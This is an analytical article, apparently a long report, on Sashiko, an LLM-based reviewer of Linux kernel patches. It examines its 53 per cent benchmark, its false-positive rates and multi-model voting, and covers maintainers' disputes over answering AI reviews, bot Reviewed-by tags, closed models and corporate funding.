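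The score had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Gushchin attributed the rise to better models, changes to the review process and better subsystem prompts. In an April email he singled out the move from Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro as a big improvement. The published figure is now more than eight months old, and a newer model might well score higher.

### Could the model have seen the answers?

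The fixes were probably too recent to be in the model's training data, where they might have let it recognise the faulty code without working out what was wrong. According to the README, the sample came from the last 1,000 commits with a Fixes tag. Linux 6.16 alone had 14,639 commits, so even if only one commit in ten carries the tag, 1,000 tagged commits would cover less than one release cycle. Most of the fixes were probably a few months old at most, and companies usually stop collecting a model's training data some months before they release it. The model may well have trained on the faulty commits, but those don't reveal the bugs.

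The answers could also have leaked through the kernel's history. Sashiko can give the model related commits, and if the test copy included commits made after the faulty one, the model could have seen the fix. To prevent this, the testers would have had to hide all the later commits.

Tuning is a more likely problem. The developers spent months improving the prompts and the process while the score rose. If they used the same 1,000 bugs to choose the improvements and to measure the result, Sashiko may do worse on new bugs. The usual precaution is to set some bugs aside for a final test, but Gushchin's announcement doesn't mention this.

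### The bugs that human reviewers missed

Gushchin defended the 53 per cent figure by saying that "100% of these issues were missed by human reviewers". The README says Sashiko is "in some sense" already better than humans.

The 100 per cent follows from how the developers chose the bugs. If a reviewer catches a bug on the mailing list, the author corrects it in the next version of the patch, so the bug never enters the kernel and never needs a fix with a Fixes tag. The sample therefore contains only bugs that human reviewers missed.

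For example, suppose patches contain 5,000 bugs and human reviewers catch 4,000 of them. The reviewers have found 80 per cent, but they score zero on a test made from the remaining 1,000. They would also score zero if they had caught only 1,000 bugs out of 2,000. Sashiko would likewise score zero on a test made from bugs that people caught and it missed.

The result is still useful to a maintainer deciding whether to add Sashiko to the existing reviews, since it estimates how many bugs Sashiko could catch that people miss. In the example, Sashiko would report about 530 of the 1,000 bugs that people missed. The result is much less useful to a maintainer who wants to replace a human reviewer, because the test doesn't show how many of the other 4,000 Sashiko would find.

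The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet, which may be harder for both models and people to find. If developers had used LLMs to find some of the 1,000 bugs, the test would favour the kinds of bug that LLMs notice.

In *False positive identification rate*, LWN reader iabervon (2026) raised a different objection, that the Fixes-tag test counts the bugs Sashiko finds but not the harm its other comments might do. If Sashiko caught half the bugs but its wrong comments led developers to add twice as many new ones, the code would get worse. That is an extreme case, and experienced developers will usually reject a wrong comment. But a newcomer who wants to satisfy a reviewer might change correct code, and the test wouldn't record it.

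### How often a comment is wrong

Gushchin wrote in March that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or reported too many unimportant problems. The README gives a false positive rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most false positives as a grey zone. It doesn't include the number of reviews checked or explain what the 20 per cent is a percentage of.

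In a grey-zone case, Sashiko might warn that a function will crash if another part of the kernel passes it a NULL pointer, although nothing in the kernel currently does. One developer might add a check in case future code does, while another might consider the check clutter and the comment a false alarm.

In the LWN comment *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) wrote that maintainers' reviews also have false positives, but "we just call them questions instead". He said most developers he had talked to found Sashiko's false-positive rate acceptable. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own recent patch series, including a few small bugs and some places that needed better comments. Counting only bugs would leave out the other useful findings.

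Measuring false positives properly would require patches that are known to be correct. A commit with no later fix may still contain an undiscovered bug. Gushchin asked for better benchmarks and suggested that a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" would help.

*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) partly answers this by testing BugStone, a system that uses an LLM to search the kernel for repeats of known mistakes. The researchers gathered 1,910 kernel patches by people who had published security studies of Linux, and kept 850 that fixed recurring mistakes. They used 80 as starting examples and tested the model on the code before and after each of the other 770 fixes, a total of 1,540 pieces of code. Any report of the mistake in the fixed code is a false alarm.

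Sashiko's developers could do the same with the fixes they already have. But BugStone's researchers excluded 1,021 patches as out of scope, including some for concurrency problems and bugs that depend on complicated connections between functions. Reviewers most need help with those bugs. The researchers also deliberately used a test set in which half the code was faulty, probably a much larger share than in ordinary patches.

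Evidence from actual reviews is patchy. Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management, has cited a hit rate of about 60 per cent for Sashiko. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Exelbierd recounts Stoakes's objection that this figure counted reviews, not individual comments. A review with one real bug and three false alarms counts as a hit.

Morton's figure is compatible with a wide range of accuracy for individual findings. Exelbierd had 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 228 for every 100 reviews. If 60 of those 100 reviews contain at least one real bug, as few as 60 of the 228 findings could be right, or 26 per cent. As many as 188 could be right, or 82 per cent, if every finding in those 60 reviews were right and the other 40 reviews had one wrong finding each. Exelbierd couldn't narrow the range because he sorted findings by which code they concerned, not by whether they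 were correct.

Reproduction tests by Wu and colleagues showed that at least 49 of a different set of 100 reviews had found a real problem.

Developers in different subsystems have also judged the false-positive rate differently. In March, a memory-management developer replied to Gushchin's announcement that the rate needed to come down "a fair bit" before Sashiko emailed reviews to that subsystem. The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux filesystem, at first sent reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer. By May they considered the rate low enough for public reviews, according to a message in the thread *Stop false review statements*. Neither message includes a figure, and the ext4 trial ended after the March message, so Sashiko may have improved in between.

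Making an LLM more cautious reduces false alarms but usually makes it miss more bugs. Gushchin and Kicinski had both encountered this problem by April, and Gushchin thought the real solution was a better model. *Learning From Developers* (2026) suggests that the program around the model can help too. The researchers studied ten years of memory-management patch reviews and built FLINT, which combines an LLM with explicit rules. They report that FLINT had a false-positive rate 1.6 times lower and found two problems in a recent version of Linux. A reduction of that size would lower a 20 per cent rate to 12.5 per cent, but two problems are too few to show how many bugs FLINT would miss.

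### From percentages to warnings

A patch author who gets a warning needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how many patches have bugs, as an invented example shows.

Suppose developers post 100 patches, ten of which contain one bug each. Sashiko finds 53 per cent of the bugs, so on average it gives 5.3 correct warnings and misses 4.7 bugs. It also wrongly warns about some of the 90 correct patches. If it does so for 20 per cent of them, it gives 18 false warnings, so only 5.3 of its 23.3 warnings are right.

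| Share of correct patches that get a false warning | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5.3 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 5% | 5.3 | 4.5 | 54% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9 | 37% |
| 20% | 5.3 | 18 | 23% |

The top and bottom rows correspond to two ways of reading the README's estimate. In one, 20 per cent of Sashiko's warnings are wrong, so a patch's author should usually believe them. In the other, 20 per cent of correct patches get a false warning, which means more than three quarters of the warnings in this example are wrong. The README probably means the first, because people who check reviews by hand naturally count how many comments are wrong.

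The result also depends on the assumption that one patch in ten has a bug. If 30 in 100 did, and Sashiko gave false warnings on 20 per cent of the correct patches, it would give 15.9 correct warnings and 14 false ones, so 53 per cent of its warnings would be right. Sashiko can therefore seem reliable to a maintainer who receives many careless patches but irritating to one whose contributors rarely make mistakes.

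Real reviews contain more comments than the example allows for. In Exelbierd's data, 252 of 406 memory-management series (62 per cent) had at least one finding. A series often contains several patches. Sashiko also reports older bugs and minor faults, so an author can receive a correct comment without having introduced a bug.

### Do several models remove hallucinations?

In the August email quoted in davidgerard's thread, Kicinski wrote that reviewing each patch with several frontier models "eliminates some hallucinations". Whether this works depends on how netdev handles disagreements between the models.

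If two models each find 54 per cent of bugs and make their mistakes independently, netdev would find 29 per cent of the bugs (0.54 × 0.54) by keeping only warnings that both models give. If it accepted a warning from either model, it would miss only the 21 per cent that both overlook (0.46 × 0.46) and find the other 79 per cent.

The next table applies these rules to the 100 patches, ten of which have a bug. Each model also wrongly warns about 20 per cent of the correct patches, and two false warnings about the same patch count as agreement.

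| Rule | Bugs found | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5.4 | 18 | 23% |
| Two models, both must agree | 2.9 | 3.6 | 45% |
| Two models, either is enough | 7.9 | 32.4 | 20% |
| Three models, two must agree | 5.6 | 9.4 | 37% |
| Three models, any one is enough | 9.0 | 43.9 | 17% |

Requiring two models to agree removes four fifths of the false warnings but misses nearly half of the bugs that one model would find. With three models, requiring two to agree roughly halves the false warnings and finds slightly more bugs than a single model. Requiring agreement could work better than the table suggests, because two models may report different nonexistent bugs in the same patch, and netdev could then discard both reports.

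A second model would add hallucinations if netdev passed on every comment, so Kicinski's claim implies that something compares or checks the results.

In his April reply to Kharat, he had described such a step as a final sweep to "coalesce" the results of three models. That could mean only merging duplicates, or it could include removing comments that turn out to be wrong. The passage in the August email gives no rule for this and doesn't mention a vote. The page about Sashiko on netdev's site repeats the 53.6 per cent result for Gemini but has no figures for netdev's own reviews.

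#### Voting and checking

Other kernel developers had already tried voting. Levin's AUTOSEL picks out fixes that the maintainers of older kernels should consider copying. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, reports that AUTOSEL has several models vote on each commit. If enough vote in favour, a person decides on the commit.

AUTOSEL's votes are easy to count because every model answers the same yes-or-no question. In a review, each model writes its own comments, so before netdev could count votes, it would need a person or another model to recognise when two differently worded comments describe the same bug.

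Another option, which could work better than voting, is to have a model check every model's warnings against the code. Checking a specific claim is often easier than finding the bug, so a warning could survive even if only one model raised it. Suppose two models together produce the 7.9 correct and 32.4 false warnings in the table, and the checker keeps 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the false ones (both rates are invented). That leaves 7.1 correct and 9.7 false warnings, so 42 per cent are right. This is almost as many as with strict agreement, and netdev finds more than twice as many bugs.

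#### Why the models' mistakes are related

The calculations so far assume that the models' mistakes are independent, but some bugs are harder for every model to find. If half of all bugs are easy and each model finds 90 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each finds 18 per cent, each model still finds 54 per cent overall. But both models find the same bug 42 per cent of the time instead of 29, and at least one finds it 66 per cent of the time instead of 79. A second model therefore adds 12 percentage points to the detection rate instead of 25.

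The models also work from much of the same material. Buchwitz noted that netdev's and Google's reviews both used Mason's prompts in April. If a prompt contains a wrong rule, like the one Tabba found in a subsystem guide, both models may repeat the mistake, and their agreement will make it look more credible. Training on much of the same public code could also cause shared mistakes. Combining models is better at removing one model's random misreadings than at removing mistakes they share.

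Kicinski noticed in April that Gemini and Claude find different things. In his example, Gemini was the only one of four models to catch mistakes in code for direct memory access by devices. These correct findings are a strong reason to run several models, but netdev would lose all of them if it kept only warnings from at least two of the four.

A small comparison from another project, DPDK, shows the same problem. DPDK is a set of libraries that lets programs handle network packets without going through the kernel. Slides for a May talk, *Yelled at by LLMs* (2026), compare six combinations of tool and model on one series of its patches. "Analyze-patch" is the project's own script, which at the time couldn't look up code outside the material it sent to the model.

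| Tool and model | Real problems found | False alarms | Followed the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on the web, Opus 4.7 | 1 big | 0 | Yes |
| Claude on the command line | 0 | 1 mild | Partly |
| Analyze-patch, Claude Sonnet | 1 minor | About 5 | No |
| Analyze-patch, Grok | 0 | About 5 | No |
| Gemini on the web | 0 | 4 | No |
| Analyze-patch, Gemini | 0 | 0 | No |

Only one combination found each real problem, so requiring two to agree would have rejected both. Accepting every report would have caught both problems but also let through about 15 false alarms. Opus 4.7, which found the big problem, was the only model that fully followed the code. One series can't show which model is best, but it suggests that letting a model read more code may help as much as adding another model. The DPDK developers reported better reviews in early tests when the model could search the code and open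 files, though each lookup added to the cost.

Kicinski's claim is therefore plausible, especially if netdev has a model check the findings. But he said the models eliminate "some" hallucinations, and neither he nor netdev has published how many, or how many real bugs the models discard by mistake.

### Estimates about bug searches and AI-written fixes

Greg Kroah-Hartman and Alexei Starovoitov have both given much worse figures for AI output in the kernel. Neither figure measures reviews of new patches, so they are not evidence that most of Sashiko's comments are wrong.

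Kroah-Hartman maintains staging, a part of the kernel for drivers that don't yet meet its usual standard. In August he announced on social media, as gregkh, that he would refuse staging patches made with an LLM, except security fixes that the author had tested on the actual hardware. Another user replied with a quote from the email behind the announcement. In it, Kroah-Hartman described LLMs as very good at finding suspected security problems in kernel code, but said that even with the best tools, "at least 1/3" of the results were wrong or harmful.

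He was writing about LLMs that look for security holes in the kernel's code. A search of code that developers have used and repaired for years may find fewer real bugs per function than a review of new patches. As in the example with 100 patches, when bugs are rarer, a larger share of warnings will be false, even if the model is no worse at reading code. Kroah-Hartman's figure was also a minimum based on experience, and he didn't describe a count.

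In July, Starovoitov (2026), in *[ANN] Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs* complained about people who had an AI tool find a bug in BPF and write a fix, then sent the patch "without much thinking". He wrote that three out of four such patches were wrong.

A patch like this can fail because the bug doesn't exist or because the fix is bad. Gushchin wrote in April that LLMs were "definitely worse" at generating code than experienced kernel developers, so bad fixes probably account for some of the failures. Starovoitov was also describing patches that their submitters hadn't checked, and a careful developer using the same model could do much better.

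He proposed checks that would also be useful for reviews. He told authors to have a different LLM review the patch and to ask it whether the bug needs fixing. He also said maintainers would ignore a fix without a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug, because he took its absence as a sign that the AI tool had invented the problem. That rule would block many fixes for hallucinated bugs, but it could also block fixes for real bugs that are hard to trigger.

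## How kernel maintainers have received the reviews

Even Sashiko's harshest critics among the maintainers accept that it finds real bugs, but maintainers disagree about what anyone should be required to do in response to its comments.

### Must authors answer every comment?

On 19 March 2026, two days after Sashiko's public launch, Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, posted the second version of nine patches to tidy up a function that handles huge pages, the large blocks in which the kernel can manage memory. Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management as a whole, replied that there were questions in the AI review. He complained that he kept merging patches and then seeing possible problems half a day later. He suggested making a series wait 24 hours while its author read the AI review and perhaps prepared a new version, and then starting the wait again.

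Two days later he went further, saying he would no longer apply any patch series that Sashiko had failed to apply, and would hold back other series until "all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted".

Stoakes, then at Oracle, begged Morton not to refuse series that Sashiko couldn't apply. Stoakes had just worked a 13-hour day revising three series, and two of them applied to Morton's tree but not to Sashiko's copy of the kernel. Gushchin explained that Sashiko couldn't yet remove the first version of a series before trying the second. Morton applies patches early so that they get more testing, so the first version is often already in his tree. His early merging could therefore make Sashiko fail on the second version, which he would then refuse under his new rule.

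Stoakes worried more about the demand for answers. In his experience, only about half of Sashiko's comments were valid. He feared that a newcomer would keep rewriting correct code to fix a hallucinated problem, or that Sashiko would contradict a human reviewer. Each run can also produce new comments, so an author might never finish answering them. And if Morton quietly left out a series because of an unanswered comment, its author might not find out until the merge window.

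Pedro Falcato, a developer at SUSE, objected that memory management had no rule that the people who know the code must approve a patch, yet Morton now wanted every patch to pass LLM review. Falcato called this "almost insulting".

Morton answered that the first rule is not to add bugs. If checking the comments meant merging less code with fewer bugs, he thought that was a good tradeoff. He also said that very little unreviewed code was merged.

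Mike Rapoport, another memory-management developer, checked that last claim. He left out DAMON, a memory-monitoring subsystem with few outside reviewers, and found that 40 per cent of commits in Linux 6.15 had neither a Reviewed-by tag nor an Acked-by tag, a lighter form of approval. By 6.19 the share had fallen to 13 per cent. Stoakes used a stricter test, counting commits that no sub-maintainer (a developer in charge of part of memory management) had written or approved. He found 229 among the 1,358 commits from 6.15 to the unfinished 7.0, or 17 per cent. In 7.0 the share had fallen to 7 per cent.

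These figures support Falcato's view, though they also show that human review was improving before Sashiko arrived. Stoakes asked why Morton would wait for an AI review but not for a sub-maintainer's.

Morton searched for his own emails mentioning Sashiko and found 22 to which patch authors had replied that changes were needed, and two to which they had replied that none were. Another 10 to 15 had no reply yet. Stoakes added ten of the unanswered emails and one unclear case to the total, which lowered the share where authors agreed that changes were needed to 22 out of 35, or 63 per cent. He added that this was a rate for whole reviews, not single comments. The sample may also overstate Sashiko's usefulness, because it contains only reviews that Morton raised with authors, and he may have ignored some that looked useless.

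Gushchin thought it unreasonable to demand an answer to everything, partly because an LLM's output changes from run to run. He did think authors should address concerns that Sashiko graded critical or high. Stoakes replied that Gushchin wasn't a memory-management maintainer and wouldn't have to deal with the consequences. Gushchin pointed out that he was one, and Stoakes apologised.

Their positions were similar. Stoakes proposed that sub-maintainers treat Sashiko as a tool and look mainly at critical and high findings, as long as checking them didn't take too long. He didn't want to require replies to every comment or require that Sashiko be able to apply the series. The main difference was that he wanted an experienced person to decide which findings mattered before an author had to act.

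Morton did not withdraw his rule in the thread or make it formal. He said he was still working out how to use the new tool. He also accepted Falcato's suggestion to require that a maintainer or reviewer write or approve every patch, as long as this applied only to mm-stable, the tree for changes that are nearly ready for Torvalds. But Morton applies the patches himself, so he can hold one back over an AI comment without a written rule.

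LWN's article on the dispute, *The role of LLMs in patch review*, called the dispute potentially relevant to many other parts of the kernel. Other maintainers have since proposed or set their own rules. In April, SeongJae Park (2026), in *[PATCH] Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile*, proposed adding a guideline on AI reviews to the document that sets out DAMON's rules. In May, KVM let the maintainers of each part decide whether patch authors must answer AI reviews.

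### Time saved and work moved

Netdev has published some of the little data on how AI review affects workload. In February, Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, looked back on the first release cycle in which an AI had reviewed every submission. The average series had gone through 2.24 versions, up from 1.96, so 100 series meant 28 more postings to read. He thought this fitted the impression that code had become harder to merge because the AI caught more problems.

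The figures are hard to interpret. The average number of versions for single patches fell from 1.37 to 1.32. The cycle also included the winter holidays and had 21 per cent fewer commits than the one before, so the mix of patches may have changed. And an extra version that removes a real bug can save much more work later. Kicinski said the AI caught many valid problems, especially in error paths, the code that handles failures.

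Some of the extra versions were less useful. As Kicinski understood it, the model can generate endless possible problems and checks them in a fairly random order. An author can fix everything it reports in version 1 and get a different list for version 2. David Hildenbrand, a memory-management maintainer, found this particularly annoying. Kicinski hoped that a more efficient process, such as Mason's newer mode, would cover more possible problems in each run.

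His main concern was that AI reviews would discourage people from reviewing. Human reviews had declined slightly that cycle, and he hoped the AI wasn't the reason. One cycle is too little evidence to tell, but a remark in May by Guenter Roeck, who maintains the hardware-monitoring drivers, suggests that the concern is reasonable. After several weeks of Sashiko reviews, Roeck said he trusted them "significantly more than human reviews", and developers who agree with him have less reason to review other people's patches.

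Inexperienced reviewers may lose the most from AI review. Laurent Pinchart, who works on media drivers, argued in the same discussion that a beginner's reviews can be noisy at first but become more valuable as they learn. An LLM doesn't learn from a maintainer's replies in that way, although its developers can improve the prompts or train a better model.

Stoakes had complained in March that Sashiko can keep producing comments as long as someone pays for the tokens, while a person has to work out whether each one is right. Netdev's maintainers were trying to check the comments before authors saw them. Kicinski estimated from a quick look at internal graphs that the reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting about 13 per cent of the time.

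Patch authors also get extra work, even from correct comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* points out that when a review mentions an old bug, the author becomes "the person who has been told about it" and may feel obliged to respond. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, a kernel maintainer, received nine replies to a series of 13 patches, and some of them explained his own changes to him. He wanted one short email listing the most serious problems.

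Other developers were glad to have the reviews. Replying to Gushchin's announcement in March, Park called Sashiko the first free web service of its kind that he knew of. He wasn't comfortable running AI tools himself and had been waiting for someone to share their results. He compared it to the arrival of ChatGPT. He was already forwarding Sashiko's comments to DAMON's mailing list by hand, so automatic email would save him work. He also asked for a way to report mistakes. Stoakes later suggested letting people mark each comment on the website with a tick or a cross.

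The ext4 developers discussed the reviews in one of their weekly video calls in May. They complained about old bugs, about timing problems too minor to matter and about suggested fixes that weren't as good as the bug reports. But Theodore Ts'o, who maintains ext4, said Sashiko was finding problems that people very familiar with the code had missed. Hillf Danton, another developer, asked whether this happened in most reviews or just a couple of times a week, but nobody in the thread answered him.

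In *Neat*, posted on LWN, calvinowens (2026) described how Sashiko caught an obvious mistake of his and then confused him with its proposed solutions. He said he had learned from having to reject false alarms, but could see why someone in a hurry would regard them only as extra work.

The type of code may explain part of the disagreement. Danilo Krummrich, who works on the core driver code, liked Sashiko's reviews of C code but found its Rust reviews somewhat weaker, with more false alarms and more missed bugs. He thought the model sometimes misinterpreted code where C and Rust interact.

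Gushchin hopes that Sashiko will eventually take over mechanical checks, such as whether each error path jumps to the right place, so that maintainers can think about design. Rapoport objected that an LLM can spot possible bugs but not code that will be hard to maintain. If both are right, AI review could save experienced reviewers some time without replacing the hardest part of their job.

### Can a bot give a Reviewed-by?

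On 15 May Sashiko replied to a patch with a Reviewed-by tag. The next day Krzysztof Kozlowski, who reviews changes to devicetree (descriptions of a machine's hardware that the kernel reads), wrote to the kernel mailing list that he would object to every such tag (*Stop false review statements*, 2026). He argued that the kernel's documentation defines the tag as a reviewer's statement of opinion, and that a tool can't have an opinion or make a statement.

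Roeck, whose subsystem had agreed to receive Sashiko's emails, replied that no rule explicitly barred a bot from giving the tag, and that he would ignore Kozlowski's objections in his own area until one did. They also disagreed about the quality of Sashiko's reviews, though neither man's estimate came from a count. Kozlowski thought roughly 80 to 90 per cent of its findings were false positives, and Roeck thought about that share were correct.

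Corbet, who had written the disputed text, then said that nobody had really been thinking about automated reviewers at the time, so he couldn't claim that it ruled them out. But he had been thinking of people, and extending the tag to bots seemed like a stretch to him.

Konstantin Ryabitsev, who develops the patch tool b4, objected to automated tools adding Reviewed-by tags. The tag makes someone partly responsible for a change, and many tools copy that person on later emails about the code. If the address belongs to a bot, a developer asking about a bug could be emailing an address that nobody reads. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, agreed that automated tools shouldn't add these tags.

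Jani Nikula, a graphics developer at Intel, was concerned about trust. Maintainers get to know a human reviewer over time, but the quality of a Sashiko review depends on the model and on how many tokens the operator is willing to buy. He found many of Sashiko's questions pretty good, but when it reported no problems, a maintainer couldn't tell how thorough the review had been. Parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to be involved in a patch, and he expected that rule to remain.

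Gushchin had only wanted to save maintainers from having to check the website to see whether a review had finished. He paused the tags and accepted Kroah-Hartman's suggestion that Sashiko report finished reviews in an ordinary sentence, which other tools wouldn't parse as a tag.

Some developers still wanted a record of the review in the commit. Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo, who contributes to Sashiko, suggested "AI-analysed-by", and Corbet suggested "Scanned-by". Kozlowski saw no use for either. The kernel doesn't record that a patch passed its other automated checkers, and he didn't expect the information to help anyone reading the commit a year later. Ts'o was willing to consider "Scanned-by" with the name of the model, but noted that it wouldn't show what the scan had found.

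Ts'o preferred a link to the email discussion, where a reader could see both the AI's comments and the author's answers. Chehab liked that idea. He also thought that an author who changed a patch because of Sashiko should explain this in the message, as authors do with human advice. Some already did. When he searched the kernel's history that weekend, he found 138 lines that mentioned Sashiko, compared with 13,140 for Smatch, an established bug-finding program.

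A link or a sentence is more useful than a tag because it can explain what changed and why. It would also avoid giving a clean AI review more authority than it deserves. Kozlowski cited a one-line patch that had a Reviewed-by from Sashiko but still wasn't good enough for the maintainer. Judging by the address in Kozlowski's link, the maintainer was Roeck.

### Closed models

When Kozlowski called Sashiko completely closed-source, Gushchin corrected him. The program is open source and can use open models. Google's service used Gemini because, as far as Gushchin knew, open models weren't as good, and running one on so many patches would take a lot of hardware. Kozlowski replied that Sashiko was open but the model doing the review was not.

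Both statements were true, and developers disagreed about which mattered more. Ts'o compared Sashiko with Intel's zero-day bot, a closed program that had tested kernel patches for years. Developers had done some grumbling about it in the bar at conferences, but they accepted it because its reports were useful. Pinchart thought the comparison was backwards, because Intel's closed program ran open tools such as compilers, while Sashiko is an open program that runs a closed model. A developer could run the same compiler to check a report from Intel's bot, but nobody outside Google can inspect Gemini or keep a copy of the version that wrote a review. Pinchart suggested a better comparison was Coverity, a commercial bug-finding program that kernel developers have long used.

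Chehab said he would prefer an open model even if it was somewhat worse. He wanted to run it on his own graphics card and check patches before posting them. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, was already using the open model Qwen 3.6 on his own computer and said it had found plenty of real bugs.

Gushchin had tried something similar on his laptop and found it far too slow. Sashiko used an average of 3.5 million tokens per patch, and his laptop ran at about 100 tokens a second at best, so reviewing one patch would take nearly ten hours. Tarreau's experience doesn't contradict this, because he was using his own setup to search for bugs, not running Sashiko's whole process.

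Gushchin's argument about quality is weaker than it was in May, because a DeepSeek model did best in the design test by Zhou and colleagues. The hardware remains a problem for volunteers, though probably not for a company or foundation willing to run an open model for the whole kernel.

### Relying on Google and Meta

Reviews use an average of 3.5 million tokens a patch, which roughly doubles the estimated cost of reviewing patches for the whole kernel, to between $770,000 and $2.6 million a year at Google's list price. Kernel developers would struggle to raise that much if Google stopped paying.

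This didn't trouble Kroah-Hartman in May. He wanted to "just take the free credits" from Google in subsystems whose maintainers liked the reviews, and said no maintainer was being forced to take part. He thought it didn't matter which model produced the reviews, and that using a model wasn't advertising it. Pinchart thought a Reviewed-by tag from an LLM was, at best, free advertising for a company that makes closed tools. Chehab suggested that companies could donate computing time for open models, instead of or as well as access to their own. That would make it easier to change sponsors, because another company could run the same model.

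The criticism after Kicinski thanked Meta in August was much angrier, and nearly all of it came from people who didn't appear to be kernel developers. In the thread that davidgerard started, one participant compared the arrangement to a protection racket, in which the companies that caused the flood of AI-written patches then supply the fix. Another thought Meta was luring Linux onto a slippery slope. Corbet, the only prominent kernel developer in the thread, objected to letting LLMs apply patches and didn't mention Meta's money. Kicinski didn't reply in the thread.

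The protection-racket comparison fits the companies that sell coding models better than it fits Meta. On the available evidence, Meta is paying for the reviews, which probably come at least partly from other companies' models. But the critics have a point about the incentives, because companies that sell LLMs can earn money both when someone generates a patch and when a subsystem's maintainers pay for another model to check it.

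Netdev also depended on Meta before Meta paid for any AI reviews. In Kicinski's February ranking of companies by patch sets reviewed, Meta came first with a score of 31, just ahead of Red Hat with 29. Kicinski alone scored 27, and the individual and company figures only fit if he is counted under Meta. If Meta lost interest, netdev could suffer more from losing its busiest human reviewer than from losing the LLM budget.

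### Torvalds in July

Torvalds posted a message on 14 July. According to It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*, he was replying to a mailing-list discussion about perceived hostility to LLMs in a post from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software. The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork* connects his message to the debate over Sashiko.

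He wrote that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who objected could fork it, meaning start a separate version, or walk away. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, he called AI a clearly useful tool, though he allowed that this might not have been so clear a year earlier. He admitted that it could be painful for maintainers because of the workload and because it kept finding embarrassing bugs. His answer was to make sure the tools helped maintainers. He added that nobody had to use AI, but that he would loudly ignore people who argued against others using it.

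This settled whether a subsystem may use AI reviews, but not the argument between Morton and Stoakes, because letting maintainers use Sashiko doesn't determine whether authors must answer it. DeVault, writing as an outside critic, said that developers who disliked AI could once avoid it by writing their own patches, but that there was now a growing expectation that they would respond to AI comments on their work. Pinchart had argued in May that using LLMs is a personal ethical decision and that maintainers shouldn't force authors to act on automated reviews. Torvalds's assurance that nobody has to use AI could support Pinchart, but it could also apply only to the tools developers choose for themselves.

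DeVault also attacked Torvalds's view that the kernel should decide such questions on technical grounds. He said Linux's licence was itself a political choice, because it pushes companies to share their changes. He thought the suggestion to fork was insincere because no group of critics could maintain something as large as Linux on its own. He was willing to believe that Sashiko gave good reviews, but asked how much carbon dioxide and fresh water a better review was worth.

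He is right that a fork isn't a realistic option for most contributors. His environmental argument would be stronger with an estimate of Sashiko's energy use, which he doesn't give. Most of the harms he describes come from the AI industry as a whole, so ending AI review of kernel patches would reduce them very little. That argument wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to taking part at all, and Torvalds's message leaves such a person few options.

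### Accepting the reviews, refusing the patches

Several of the maintainers who complain most about AI-written patches use or support AI reviews. Stoakes is the clearest case. The day after Gushchin announced Sashiko, Stoakes thanked him, called it "definitely very useful as an additional tool" and said he was going to fix bugs it had found in his own series. However, he found it noisier than Mason's prompts with Claude. In November he decided to review less because of the volume of AI-generated patches, not because of Sashiko.

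Kroah-Hartman was happy to accept Google's free reviews in May, and in August he banned most LLM-made patches from staging. Starovoitov complained in July about unchecked AI-written fixes for BPF, though BPF was one of the first subsystems to email AI reviews. These positions are consistent, because a maintainer can ignore a bad comment but has to deal with a bad patch once it is merged.

In the April discussion of Gushchin's announcement, Ts'o warned about copyright in LLM-generated documentation but said developers could safely ignore the issue when an LLM only reviews code.

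Torvalds also treats AI bug reports as a separate problem. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reports that in May, two months before he defended AI tools, he wrote that these reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because different people kept reporting the same bugs. Patch reviews don't cause this duplication, since each one concerns a newly posted patch.

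The public arguments of the autumn were mostly about patches. In October the maintainers agreed on how authors should disclose AI help, and in November Torvalds commented on the flood of AI-prompted fixes. Brown, in the Linux Magazine column *Zack's Kernel News*, expects many other projects to follow whatever approach Linux takes to AI-generated patches. The magazine has also run the headline "Linux 7.4 is 'Much Healthier' Thanks to AI", which doesn't name the person it quotes or make clear whether the credit belongs to AI reviews, bug searches or patches.
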